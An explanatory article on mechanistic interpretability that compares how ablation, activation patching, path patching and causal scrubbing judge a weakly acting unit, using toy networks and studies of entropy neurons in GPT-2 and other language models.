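# Evidence that a weakly acting unit in a neural network matters

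## How parts of a language model affect its output

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these predictions in terms of the network's internal parts. Some parts have little direct effect on the output, but the prediction still depends on them because they act through other parts. To show that such a part matters, a researcher changes its activity, runs the rest of the model and compares the new output with the original. How to interpret the comparison depends on how the parts are connected.

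### From text to a final state

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

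Most later work relies on the description of this stack of layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds the negative of that output.

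Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a head working at the last token could bring over information from "Colosseum", which the model needs to predict "Rome". The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add. The weights determine which positions a head takes information from, and separate matrices determine what information it takes, so an earlier part of the model can influence either the choice of positions or the information taken from them.

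The MLP works on one position at a time. In the notation of Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}},$$

where φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The numbers that come out of φ are the neurons' activations. A neuron with activation *n* adds *n* times a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream.

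A unit here is any internal part whose activity an experimenter can change separately: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in the residual stream. Units are convenient places to intervene, but they are not necessarily the natural parts of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites evidence that single neurons and heads often serve several unrelated purposes and that some representations may span layers.

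### From the final state to the logits

After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream at the last position. In GPT-2 the operation is LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}.$$

LayerNorm subtracts the average *m(x)* of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by the scale factor *s(x)*, which is essentially their standard deviation, and then multiplies each entry by a learned amount γ and adds a learned amount β. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that doesn't subtract the average or add β.

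The unembedding matrix then turns the normalized vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the vector. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually track a logit difference, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most because each unit adds a roughly fixed amount to it. In contrast, a unit that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

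### The direct effect, and why it is approximate

Since the final state *x* is a sum, the logit is nearly a sum too. Write the final state as the token's own vector *o₀* plus the outputs *o₁* to *o_N* of all the units at that position. Then the logit of token *v* is

$$z_v = \frac{1}{s(x)}\sum_{i=0}^{N} w_v \cdot \bigl(o_i - m(o_i)\bigr) + c_v,$$

where *w_v* is the token's unembedding row with γ multiplied in and *c_v* is a constant that comes from β. Each term of the sum is the direct effect of one unit on that logit: the projection of its output onto the token's unembedding direction, divided by the scale. Researchers call the procedure direct logit attribution. Even the term for *o₀* has a meaning. It links the current token straight to the next one, and Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" raising the score of "Obama".

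Only units at the last position appear in the sum. A neuron active at "Colosseum" has no direct effect on the word after "of", however strongly it fires, because its information can reach the last position only through an attention head.

The difficulty lies in *s(x)*. Every unit contributes to it, so removing a unit changes the divisor for all the others. Suppose the units' projections add up to *C*, one unit supplies *c* of that, and its removal changes the scale from *s* to *s′*. The logit then falls by

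$$\frac{C}{s} - \frac{C-c}{s'} = \frac{c}{s'} + C\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right).$$

Even when *c* is zero, the logit changes if the scale changes. The terms add up exactly to the logit (apart from the constant) only if the scale keeps its value from the original run.

Researchers differ on whether to count the change in scale as a direct or an indirect effect. This report follows Stolfo and colleagues, who freeze the scale when they measure a direct effect and count the rest as indirect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) recompute the scale and count the whole result as direct, which let them measure how much freezing the scale leaves out. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared the projection of each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the actual change in the correct token's logit after subtracting the head's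 output from the final state. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect. When they replaced the normalization with a fixed linear operation and fine-tuned the model to work without it, the discrepancy fell to zero, as it must when the operation is linear.

Whether an error of half the effect matters depends on what the projection is for. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how the model completes a range of years with a later year, checked its projections against interventions on the direct path from each unit to the logits. The two showed the same pattern across years and differed only in magnitude. The projection is probably most reliable for units that write strongly toward the tokens in question and least reliable for units that write long vectors in other directions.

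Researchers still use the approximation on current models. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) applies it to Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3, which all use RMSNorm, on the grounds that the omitted term acts almost like a common rescaling at each step. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes out the same sum and states that it ignores normalization.

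Some language models no longer use a single running sum. *mHC* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a design that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams with learned mixing between them, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports a language model with four such streams. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a related design that replaces the plain sum with a weighted mixture whose weights depend on the content. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, warn that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. In their experiments on a multi-stream model, they froze the mixing weights at their original values. Like freezing the LayerNorm scale, this keeps the contributions additive but leaves out any effect a unit has by changing the weights.

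### Indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines a unit's total, direct and indirect effects on the model's output. To measure the total effect, one changes the unit's activity and lets everything after it recompute. To measure the direct effect, one changes the unit but resets all the others to their original values. To measure the indirect effect, one keeps the unit's own contribution as it was and lets the later parts of the model respond as if it had changed.

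An example with small numbers shows how much these can differ. In the table, the other units together give "Rome" a logit of 5, and the scale stays fixed. A positive effect means the unit raises the logit.

| What happens | Logit with the unit | Logit without it | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: the unit writes 0, and a later neuron writes +3 only if the unit is active | 8 | 5 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
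| Erasure: the unit writes +2, and a later neuron responds by writing −2 | 5 | 5 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Self-repair: the unit writes +2, and a later head writes +2 only if the unit is missing | 7 | 7 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The relay is the plainest case of a unit that matters without acting directly on the output. Erasure and self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues both describe with toy equations, produce identical rows of effects for different reasons. In erasure, the unit's contribution never reaches the output, whereas in self-repair it does, and a substitute replaces it only when the experimenter removes it. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by looking at what the later unit writes in the intact run.

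The direct and indirect effects in the table add up to the total effect because the scale does not change. When the scale does change, they may not. Suppose the projections sum to 10 and the scale is 2, so the logit is 5. If removing a unit that supplies 2 of the 10 also lowers the scale to 1.6, the logit is 8/1.6, which is still 5, so the total effect is zero. The direct effect is 5 − 8/2 = 1, and the effect through the scale alone is 5 − 10/1.6 = −1.25. These sum to −0.25, and the remaining 0.25 is an interaction that arises only when the sum and the scale change together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind: the effect of swapping one input for another splits into a direct part, an indirect part and an interaction.

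Direct and total effects also diverge in real models. *The Hydra Effect* measured every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. Removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined the 45 heads and MLP layers with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers in DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Their total effects followed their direct effects "only somewhat". The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while a head in layer 24 had a large total effect that acted mostly through other heads.

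Papers in this literature sometimes use different terms for the same quantity, which can mislead readers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the input as the cause and the unit as a mediator between input and output. It uses "indirect effect" for the full change in output after an intervention on the unit, which McGrath and colleagues call the "total effect."

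### Three meanings of "weak"

A unit may be called weak because its activation is close to zero on a given input. Low activation alone is little evidence of how much the unit matters, because a neuron's contribution also depends on the length and direction of its output weights. Similarly, a large connection between units can have little influence. In the one-layer transformer of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the logits raises the logit for "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Its measured influence on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential connections from the same token, because other paths outweigh it.

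A unit with a low direct effect may well be highly active. It may write in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, act at an earlier token position, or add almost the same amount to every token's logit, which softmax cancels.

Removing some units on their own has only a small total effect. Such a unit may be idle, other parts of the model may cancel its effect or be able to take over its role, or it may be one of many small contributors. In the same one-layer transformer, deleting the least influential 70% of connections raised the loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) by only 0.01, but deleting 85% raised it by 0.1. All of these effects also depend on the input, so a unit with a small average effect can still be decisive on a few prompts.

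### Three meanings of "matters"

In the strongest everyday sense, a unit "matters" if it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that removing the unit breaks the behaviour. A different claim is that the unit is enough, meaning that restoring its normal activity in a run where the behaviour has failed brings the behaviour back. Researchers test these claims with several kinds of intervention, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

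Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show the difference between a unit that is necessary for a behaviour and one that is sufficient. If a later unit responds only when A and B are both active, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If it responds when either is active, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In the second case, removing A alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only that test would call A unimportant. Restoring a late unit's normal activity can also bring back the behaviour without showing that the unit is sufficient on its own, because that activity already contains information produced by a long chain of earlier units.

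Finally, a unit can matter because it carries information along a path that the model uses. A difference in the input changes the unit, which changes a particular later unit, which changes the output. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two arrangements that look the same when one changes unit A and measures only the output. In one, A affects the output solely through unit B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or dampens it. Telling them apart requires an intervention that confines the change to chosen connections. A path can also be used without being necessary, as with the either-or gate when A and B are both active and either alone would be enough.

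## Four tests tried on one small network

To find out whether a unit matters, researchers mostly use ablation, activation patching, path patching or causal scrubbing. These tests can give different answers about the same unit, and in a real model nobody knows the right answer in advance. It helps to try them first on a network small enough to work out by hand. The invented network used here has an input *x* that is either 0 or 1, three units and an output *y*:

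$$A = x, \qquad B = 4A, \qquad C = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } x = 1 \text{ and } B = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad y = B + C.$$

The clean input is *x* = 1, which gives A = 1, B = 4, C = 0 and *y* = 4. The corrupted input is *x* = 0, which makes every unit and the output 0. A has no direct connection to the output, so its direct effect is zero and it can act only through B. C is a backup that switches on if *x* is 1 and B is inactive, which never happens in the intact network.

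### Ablation

An ablation overwrites a unit's activity during an ordinary run and lets everything after the unit recompute. Its variants differ in the value the experimenter puts in.

Zero ablation sets A to 0. On the clean input, B then falls to 0, C rises to 4, and *y* stays at 4. This supports only the claim that the network can output 4 without A when *x* = 1 and C is free to change. It does not show that A was idle, because in the intact run the whole output came through A.

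Mean ablation sets A to its average, which is 0.5 if the two inputs are equally common. B becomes 2, which is enough to keep C off, and *y* falls by 2. This drop is the network's response to a value of A that no input produces, so it doesn't show that A supplies half the output. The drop also depends on which inputs go into the average. If a fraction *p* of them have *x* = 1, the drop is 4(1 − *p*), which approaches 4 as *p* shrinks. But at *p* = 0 the average is 0, C switches on, and the drop disappears.

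Resample ablation copies A's activity from another input chosen at random. On the clean input, a copied 1 changes nothing and a copied 0 activates C, so *y* is 4 either way. The copied values average 0.5, but the result differs from mean ablation because C responds to B in an all-or-nothing way.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a unit's activity, because later units may rely on its average activity as a constant input. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced activities with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names, computed separately for each sentence template. These averages keep the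 grammar but remove the information that one name occurs twice. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept that information, since a name occurs twice in all of them.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activity into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. A unit that mostly supplies a constant can therefore look important under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation.

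*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes optimal ablation as replacing a unit's activity with the constant that minimizes the model's loss. For A, that constant is 0. With A fixed at 0, the small network gives the right output on both inputs, so it does not need A.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems. Performance dropped by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with averages, a gap smaller than the variation between data samples. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that respond to grammar. Across grammatical phenomena, the drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in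 five model families, including Llama and Mistral, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. This is probably because average activities are close to zero in those five families and often far from it in GPT-2. The choice mattered most in GPT-2, where researchers made many of the founding discoveries.

The value from a matched input can differ from both. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the highest attribution scores for language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points when counterfactual values replaced the neurons' activations and by 6.2 when averages did. Ablating the same neurons had almost no effect on other kinds of task under either method. Both methods therefore indicated that the neurons were specialized, but their estimates of the neurons' importance differed by a factor of about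 three.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation can show whether a model uses some information, but not how the model uses it. This is true whatever value an experimenter puts in.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching copies a unit's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, though some papers also count ablations as patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first processes the clean input and saves the activities. The second processes the corrupted input and records the output. The third repeats the corrupted run with one unit's clean activity restored. This procedure is called denoising, while noising swaps the two inputs, putting a corrupted activity into the clean run.

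Noising A means running *x* = 1 with A set to 0. C takes over and *y* does not change. This matches zero ablation only because A's corrupted value is 0. Denoising A means running *x* = 0 with A set to 1. B becomes 4, C stays off because *x* is 0, and *y* rises from 0 to 4.

The two results are compatible because the tests start from different inputs. Noising starts from the clean input and shows that the network can maintain its output without A's clean activity. Denoising starts from the corrupted input, where restoring A's clean activity is enough to restore the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the gap between the two measurements is an interaction, the amount by which A's effect depends on the state of the other units.

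Copying a value from a real run avoids values that never occur, such as 0.5, but it doesn't guarantee a natural state. A = 0 and *x* = 1 each occur normally but never together, and only that combination activates C. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that, for most shapes of the natural range, mixing individual activities from different inputs will eventually produce states outside it. They regard this as harmless when later layers ignore the difference and as a problem when it activates an otherwise dormant pathway, as happens here with C. The noising result is therefore good evidence about what would happen without A, but poor evidence about how the intact network reaches 4.

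### Path patching

When an experimenter noises A, the change reaches the output by two routes. B falls by 4, and C, which reads B, rises by 4. Path patching separates the routes by letting the changed value travel only along chosen connections. Measuring the path from A through B to the output takes four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted input and save A, which is 0.
2. Run the clean input and save every unit: A = 1, B = 4, C = 0.
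3. Run the clean input with A set to 0 and C frozen at its saved value of 0. Recompute B, which becomes 0, and save it.
4. Run the clean input with B set to the value from pass 3 and C still frozen at 0. The output is 0.

The output falls by 4, so the path from A through B carries the entire output in the clean run. This does not show that the network would fail without A, because the experimenter has prevented C from responding.

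An experimenter can also send the change only along the path from A through B to C. C then receives B's value as 0 and switches on, while the output still receives it as 4. The result is *y* = 8, a rise of 4. The two path effects, −4 and +4, cancel, which is why noising produced a change of zero.

Details of the procedure can change the result. Wang and colleagues, who introduced path patching, freeze the other heads in pass 3 but recompute everything after the receiving unit in pass 4. With B as the receiver, C would switch on in the last pass and *y* would stay at 4. Their version measures the effect of the connection from A to B, including all its later consequences, rather than the effect of one complete route to the output.

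They also freeze only attention heads and recompute the MLPs, so the direct effect they report for a head on the logits includes anything the head does through later MLPs. If A and C were heads and B an MLP, their method would give A a direct effect of 4. The stricter definition, which holds all later units fixed, gives 0. "Direct effects" from two papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers froze different units.

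*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. It duplicates shared units until every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. In the small network, C and the output would each take input from a separate copy of B, and the experimenter could feed the corrupted input to one copy and the clean input to the other.

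In a language model, researchers usually work backwards from the logits. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) illustrate the procedure with a pair of prompts about Matthew and Robert that differ only in who "gave a ring to" the other. They patched each head in GPT-2 Medium along its path to the logits and selected the heads with the largest effects. Then they patched earlier heads along their paths into those heads, and so on back through the model. A head with no direct effect on the logits can still turn up in the later rounds.

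A cruder way to stop C from compensating is to remove it. Removing A alone leaves *y* unchanged, as does removing C alone, since C is already 0. Removing both lowers *y* by 4, so on the clean input A and C act like the either-or gate described earlier. In this network, removing both sets the units to the same values as the path patch, because C's clean value is 0. In general, removing a backup and freezing it at its clean value are different interventions.

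C is even harder to find than A. Its activity is 0 in both runs, so copying it between the runs has no effect, and patching one unit at a time would never reveal C.

### Scrubbing the claim that A is irrelevant

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activities an experimenter can resample without changing the behaviour. (The full method also resamples the activities that are relevant under the explanation, using inputs that are equivalent under it.) To test the simple hypothesis "A is irrelevant", the experimenter replaces A with its value on a random input and checks the output for both values of *x*.

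When *x* = 1, the network outputs 4 whatever the replacement. When *x* = 0, half of the replacements set A to 1. B then becomes 4, and the network outputs 4 instead of 0. The hypothesis fails, though it would have passed if the experimenter had tested only clean inputs.

This is consistent with the optimal ablation, in which the network worked perfectly with A stuck at 0. The network can do without A, but some values of A still change the output.

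Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score hypotheses by the average unexplained effect, the average difference between the original output and the output after the experimenter replaces everything that the hypothesis calls unimportant. Here there are four equally likely pairs of original and replacement inputs. One pair gives an error of 4 and the others give none, so the average is 1. Replacing the whole input produces an average difference of 2. By their formula, the hypothesis explains

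$$1 - \frac{1}{2} = 50\%$$

of the behaviour. A score of 50% for a false claim about the only unit that normally drives B suggests that such a percentage means little until one compares it with the scores of rival hypotheses.

### A network that gives the opposite results

The second network has no backup. Two units must be active together:

$$A = x, \qquad D = x, \qquad G = 4AD, \qquad y = G.$$

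As before, the clean and corrupted outputs are 4 and 0, and A has no direct path to the output. The table lists the effect of each test of A in both networks.

| Test of A | Change in *y*, network with a backup | Change in *y*, network with G = 4AD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, *x* = 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Mean ablation (A = 0.5), *x* = 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Resample ablation, *x* = 1, average | 0 | −2 |
| Optimal ablation, both inputs | 0 (A stuck at 0) | 0 (A stuck at 1) |
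| Noising | 0 | −4 |
| Denoising | +4 | 0 |
| Path patching into the clean run, through B or G | −4 | −4 |
| Scrubbing "A is irrelevant" | Wrong half the time when *x* = 0 | Wrong half the time when *x* = 1 |

G is a gate that needs both of its inputs, so A is necessary but not sufficient. Noising therefore detects A but denoising does not, and the same holds for D. A researcher who relied on denoising would dismiss A in this network, just as relying on noising would lead them to dismiss it in the network with a backup.

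Mean ablation gives −2 with or without the backup, so it doesn't distinguish the two networks. Path patching also gives the same result for both, but only because the table reports it in the noising direction. Patching the clean value of A into the corrupted run along the same paths gives +4 with the backup and 0 without it.

The optimal ablation shows that A is necessary only in a limited sense. With A stuck at 1, the second network still works on both inputs, since D carries the same information. The network needs A to be active but not to vary with the input. Noising alone cannot distinguish these two needs, because it changes A to the one value that shuts G off.

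### Choosing the corrupted input

The small networks have only one possible corrupted input, but a sentence can be corrupted in many ways, each of which reveals different units. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activities from an Italian translation locates units that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates units that track the landmark. Neither comparison would find a unit that registers only that the sentence states a fact, because all the prompts state one. A null result therefore means that the unit did not affect the output through the particular difference between the two prompts.

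Zhang and Nanda showed that activation patching can give different results depending on how the prompt is corrupted. Wang and colleagues had identified three heads in GPT-2 Small, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output in IOI prompts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, activation patching missed most of these heads. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every variant of the method found all three. The first corruption switches which name is correct but leaves both names in the opening clause, while the second replaces the names that the name movers copy.

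Some experiments create the corrupted input by adding random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. This needs no matched sentence, but it may disrupt more than the information being tested. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average of 58% of their attention. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads still attended to the correct name, which was now the other one. After they added noise, the heads gave one name 26% of their attention and the other 21%. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers then recovered only 49% of the lost logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap. Noise seems to have damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information, so Zhang and Nanda recommend using a matched sentence whenever one is available.

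Even when the corrupted prompt is a well-formed sentence, a larger change to the prompt can alter the ranking of units. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by noising and by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. A small change isolates one piece of information but misses units that handle anything else. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest using narrow changes to explore a model and a wide range of prompts to confirm that an explanation covers every relevant unit.

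### Choosing the metric

An experimenter also has to choose a number to compare between runs. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda use the normalized logit difference,

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where LD is the logit difference. The score is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it restores the clean result completely. If *y* in the small networks stands for the logit difference, denoising A scores 1 in the network with a backup and 0 in the other.

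Measuring probability can miss units that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the correct name's logit in IOI. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Restoring either head could hardly lower it further, so a search based on probability found neither, while one based on logit difference found both.

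Heimersheim and Nanda describe how logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model may weaken that preference and raise the logit difference, as if it had restored the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

Accuracy is a coarser measure because it changes only when the output crosses a threshold. Mean ablation lowers *y* from 4 to 2 in both small networks. An experimenter who counts any output above 1 as correct would report no effect, and one who requires an output above 3 would report complete failure.

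It also matters whether effects are averaged before or after taking their size. In the network with a backup, mean ablation lowers *y* by 2 when *x* = 1 and raises it by 2 when *x* = 0. The average output is 2 both before and after ablation, so comparing averages would show no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about this cancellation, and their unexplained effect avoids it by taking the size of the error on each input before averaging. They also describe a case in which cancellation is useful. A researcher looking for where a model stores the sizes of animals could use prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger in one half and which is smaller in the other. A unit that merely favours common words helps on one half and hurts on the other, so averaging first removes it from the results.

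## Neurons that set confidence without favouring any word

The last layer of GPT-2 Small contains a few neurons with unusually large output weights and almost no direct effect on the choice of word. Large weights are costly in training, because weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, shrinks any weight that does not improve predictions enough to offset it. A large weight that survives therefore suggests that the neuron does something useful. Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov, who described these neurons in 2023, speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and noticed that raising their activations changed the entropy of the output more than raising those of other neurons did. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

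$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

Gurnee's group named these neurons entropy neurons, and Stolfo and colleagues worked out how they act. Neurons in the last layer make a good test case because no later head or neuron can respond to them. Any effect they have beyond their direct one must therefore pass through the final LayerNorm.

### Where the neurons write

To find the neurons, Stolfo and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights *w* with the unembedding row *w_v* of every token and computed

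$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_v\!\left(\frac{w_v \cdot w}{\|w_v\|\,\|w\|}\right).$$

A low LogitVar means that the neuron pushes all the logits by about the same amount, which softmax cancels. The formula divides by the length of *w*, so LogitVar depends only on the direction in which the neuron writes. Six neurons in GPT-2 Small were selected because they combined a low LogitVar with a long *w*.

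A long vector can leave the logits almost unchanged, which is odd because the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits and so could give every direction in the residual stream a visible effect. A singular value decomposition splits the stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, the size of the change in the logits after a step of length 1 in that direction. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755, so steps along the last dozen or so directions barely change the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions the unembedding's effective null space, and all six neurons write almost exclusively there.

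The null space may be partly a by-product of the training method. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small research model, that differed only in the use of dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest.

### How a longer vector lowers confidence

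Suppose the final state has a standard deviation of 3 without the neuron, and LayerNorm divides by this value. The neuron adds a vector with a standard deviation of 4, at right angles to the rest of the state, which raises the LayerNorm scale to √(3² + 4²) = 5. Three candidate words, A, B and C, have projections of 15, 9 and 3, which the neuron doesn't change. Dividing by the scale gives logits of 5, 3 and 1 without the neuron, and 3, 1.8 and 0.6 with it.

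| Measure | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | A | A |
| Logit difference, A minus B | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Probability of A | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Loss if A is the right word | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Loss if C is the right word | 4.14 | 2.73 |
| Average loss if A is right 88% of the time and C 12% | 0.623 | 0.619 |

The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the right word. The neuron makes the model less confident without changing its first choice, so the loss is slightly higher when that choice is right and much lower when it is wrong.

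Rescaling can change the ranking of words only slightly. LayerNorm adds its learned constant β after dividing by the scale, so two nearly tied words may swap places when the divided part shrinks. RMSNorm has no β, so rescaling never changes the ranking.

### Freezing the scale

If this account is right, an entropy neuron should lose most of its effect when an experimenter stops the scale from responding. Write L(*x*, *s*) for the loss when the model divides the final state *x* by *s*, and *x*⁻ for the final state after mean ablation of the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues measured

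$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|L(x, s(x)) - L(x^{-}, s(x^{-}))\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|L(x, s(x)) - L(x^{-}, s(x))\bigr|.$$

Their measure of how much of the effect depends on LayerNorm is 1 − DE/TE, where TE is the total effect and DE is the direct effect, with the scale frozen. In the example above, removing the neuron with the scale frozen at 5 changes nothing, so DE is 0 and the measure is 1.

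They ran both versions on 25,600 tokens of web text for the six selected entropy neurons and for 100 random neurons from the same model. Total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons. Across the last layer, the neurons that wrote the largest share of their output into the null space also depended most on LayerNorm.

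The same pattern appeared in Meta's much larger LLaMA2 7B, even though it uses RMSNorm. Stolfo and colleagues also ablated last-layer neurons in this model over 4,000 tokens, and found that ablating the entropy neurons changed entropy substantially but rarely changed the most likely token. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Google's Gemma 2B, where most of the effect of the supposed entropy neurons was direct.

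These percentages are not exact shares of the total effect. DE and TE are both averages of absolute changes, so when a neuron's direct effect and its rescaling push the loss in opposite directions, DE can exceed TE and make the measure negative. Stolfo and colleagues found this when they applied the same formula to a different kind of neuron, which raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the token's log frequency. Instead of freezing the scale, they froze the part of the logits that tracks token frequency, and some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B scored well below zero. A score near 1 is still good evidence that an effect needs LayerNorm, but an intermediate score could result from two larger effects that partly cancel.

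### When the neurons are active

An average over web text shows little about when a neuron is useful. Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the strongest of the six. They capped its activation at the average and examined the loss on each token. The neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong, as the table shows. In one passage, the model strongly but wrongly expected the fragment "Mes" to continue as "otherapy", and the neuron was active and reduced the penalty.

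The neuron's effect was largest on repeated text. Language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads make the next token easy to predict when a passage repeats. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages, repeated each one, and held the neuron at its first-pass average during the second pass. Entropy fell by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, it fell by up to 20%. Entropy is already low when text repeats, so a 70% drop there is smaller in absolute terms than the same percentage drop would be on text that doesn't repeat. Holding two of the other entropy neurons at their averages slightly raised entropy, so the six neurons do not all affect entropy in the same direction.

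The induction heads partly control the neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one of these heads, in layer 5, to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation on the second pass fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that text is repeating, and much less to which token the head attends to. The head's direct contribution to the neuron's input was often negative, which suggests that other heads and MLPs in between convert the signal. Direct logit attribution would miss this whole route, which runs from the head through these intermediate units to the neuron, then to the scale, and then to the logits.

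### Models without LayerNorm

When the scale is frozen during one measurement, the model still relies on LayerNorm everywhere else. In 2025, Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism more drastically, using the LayerNorm-free versions of GPT-2 described earlier. A control model was fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept its LayerNorm.

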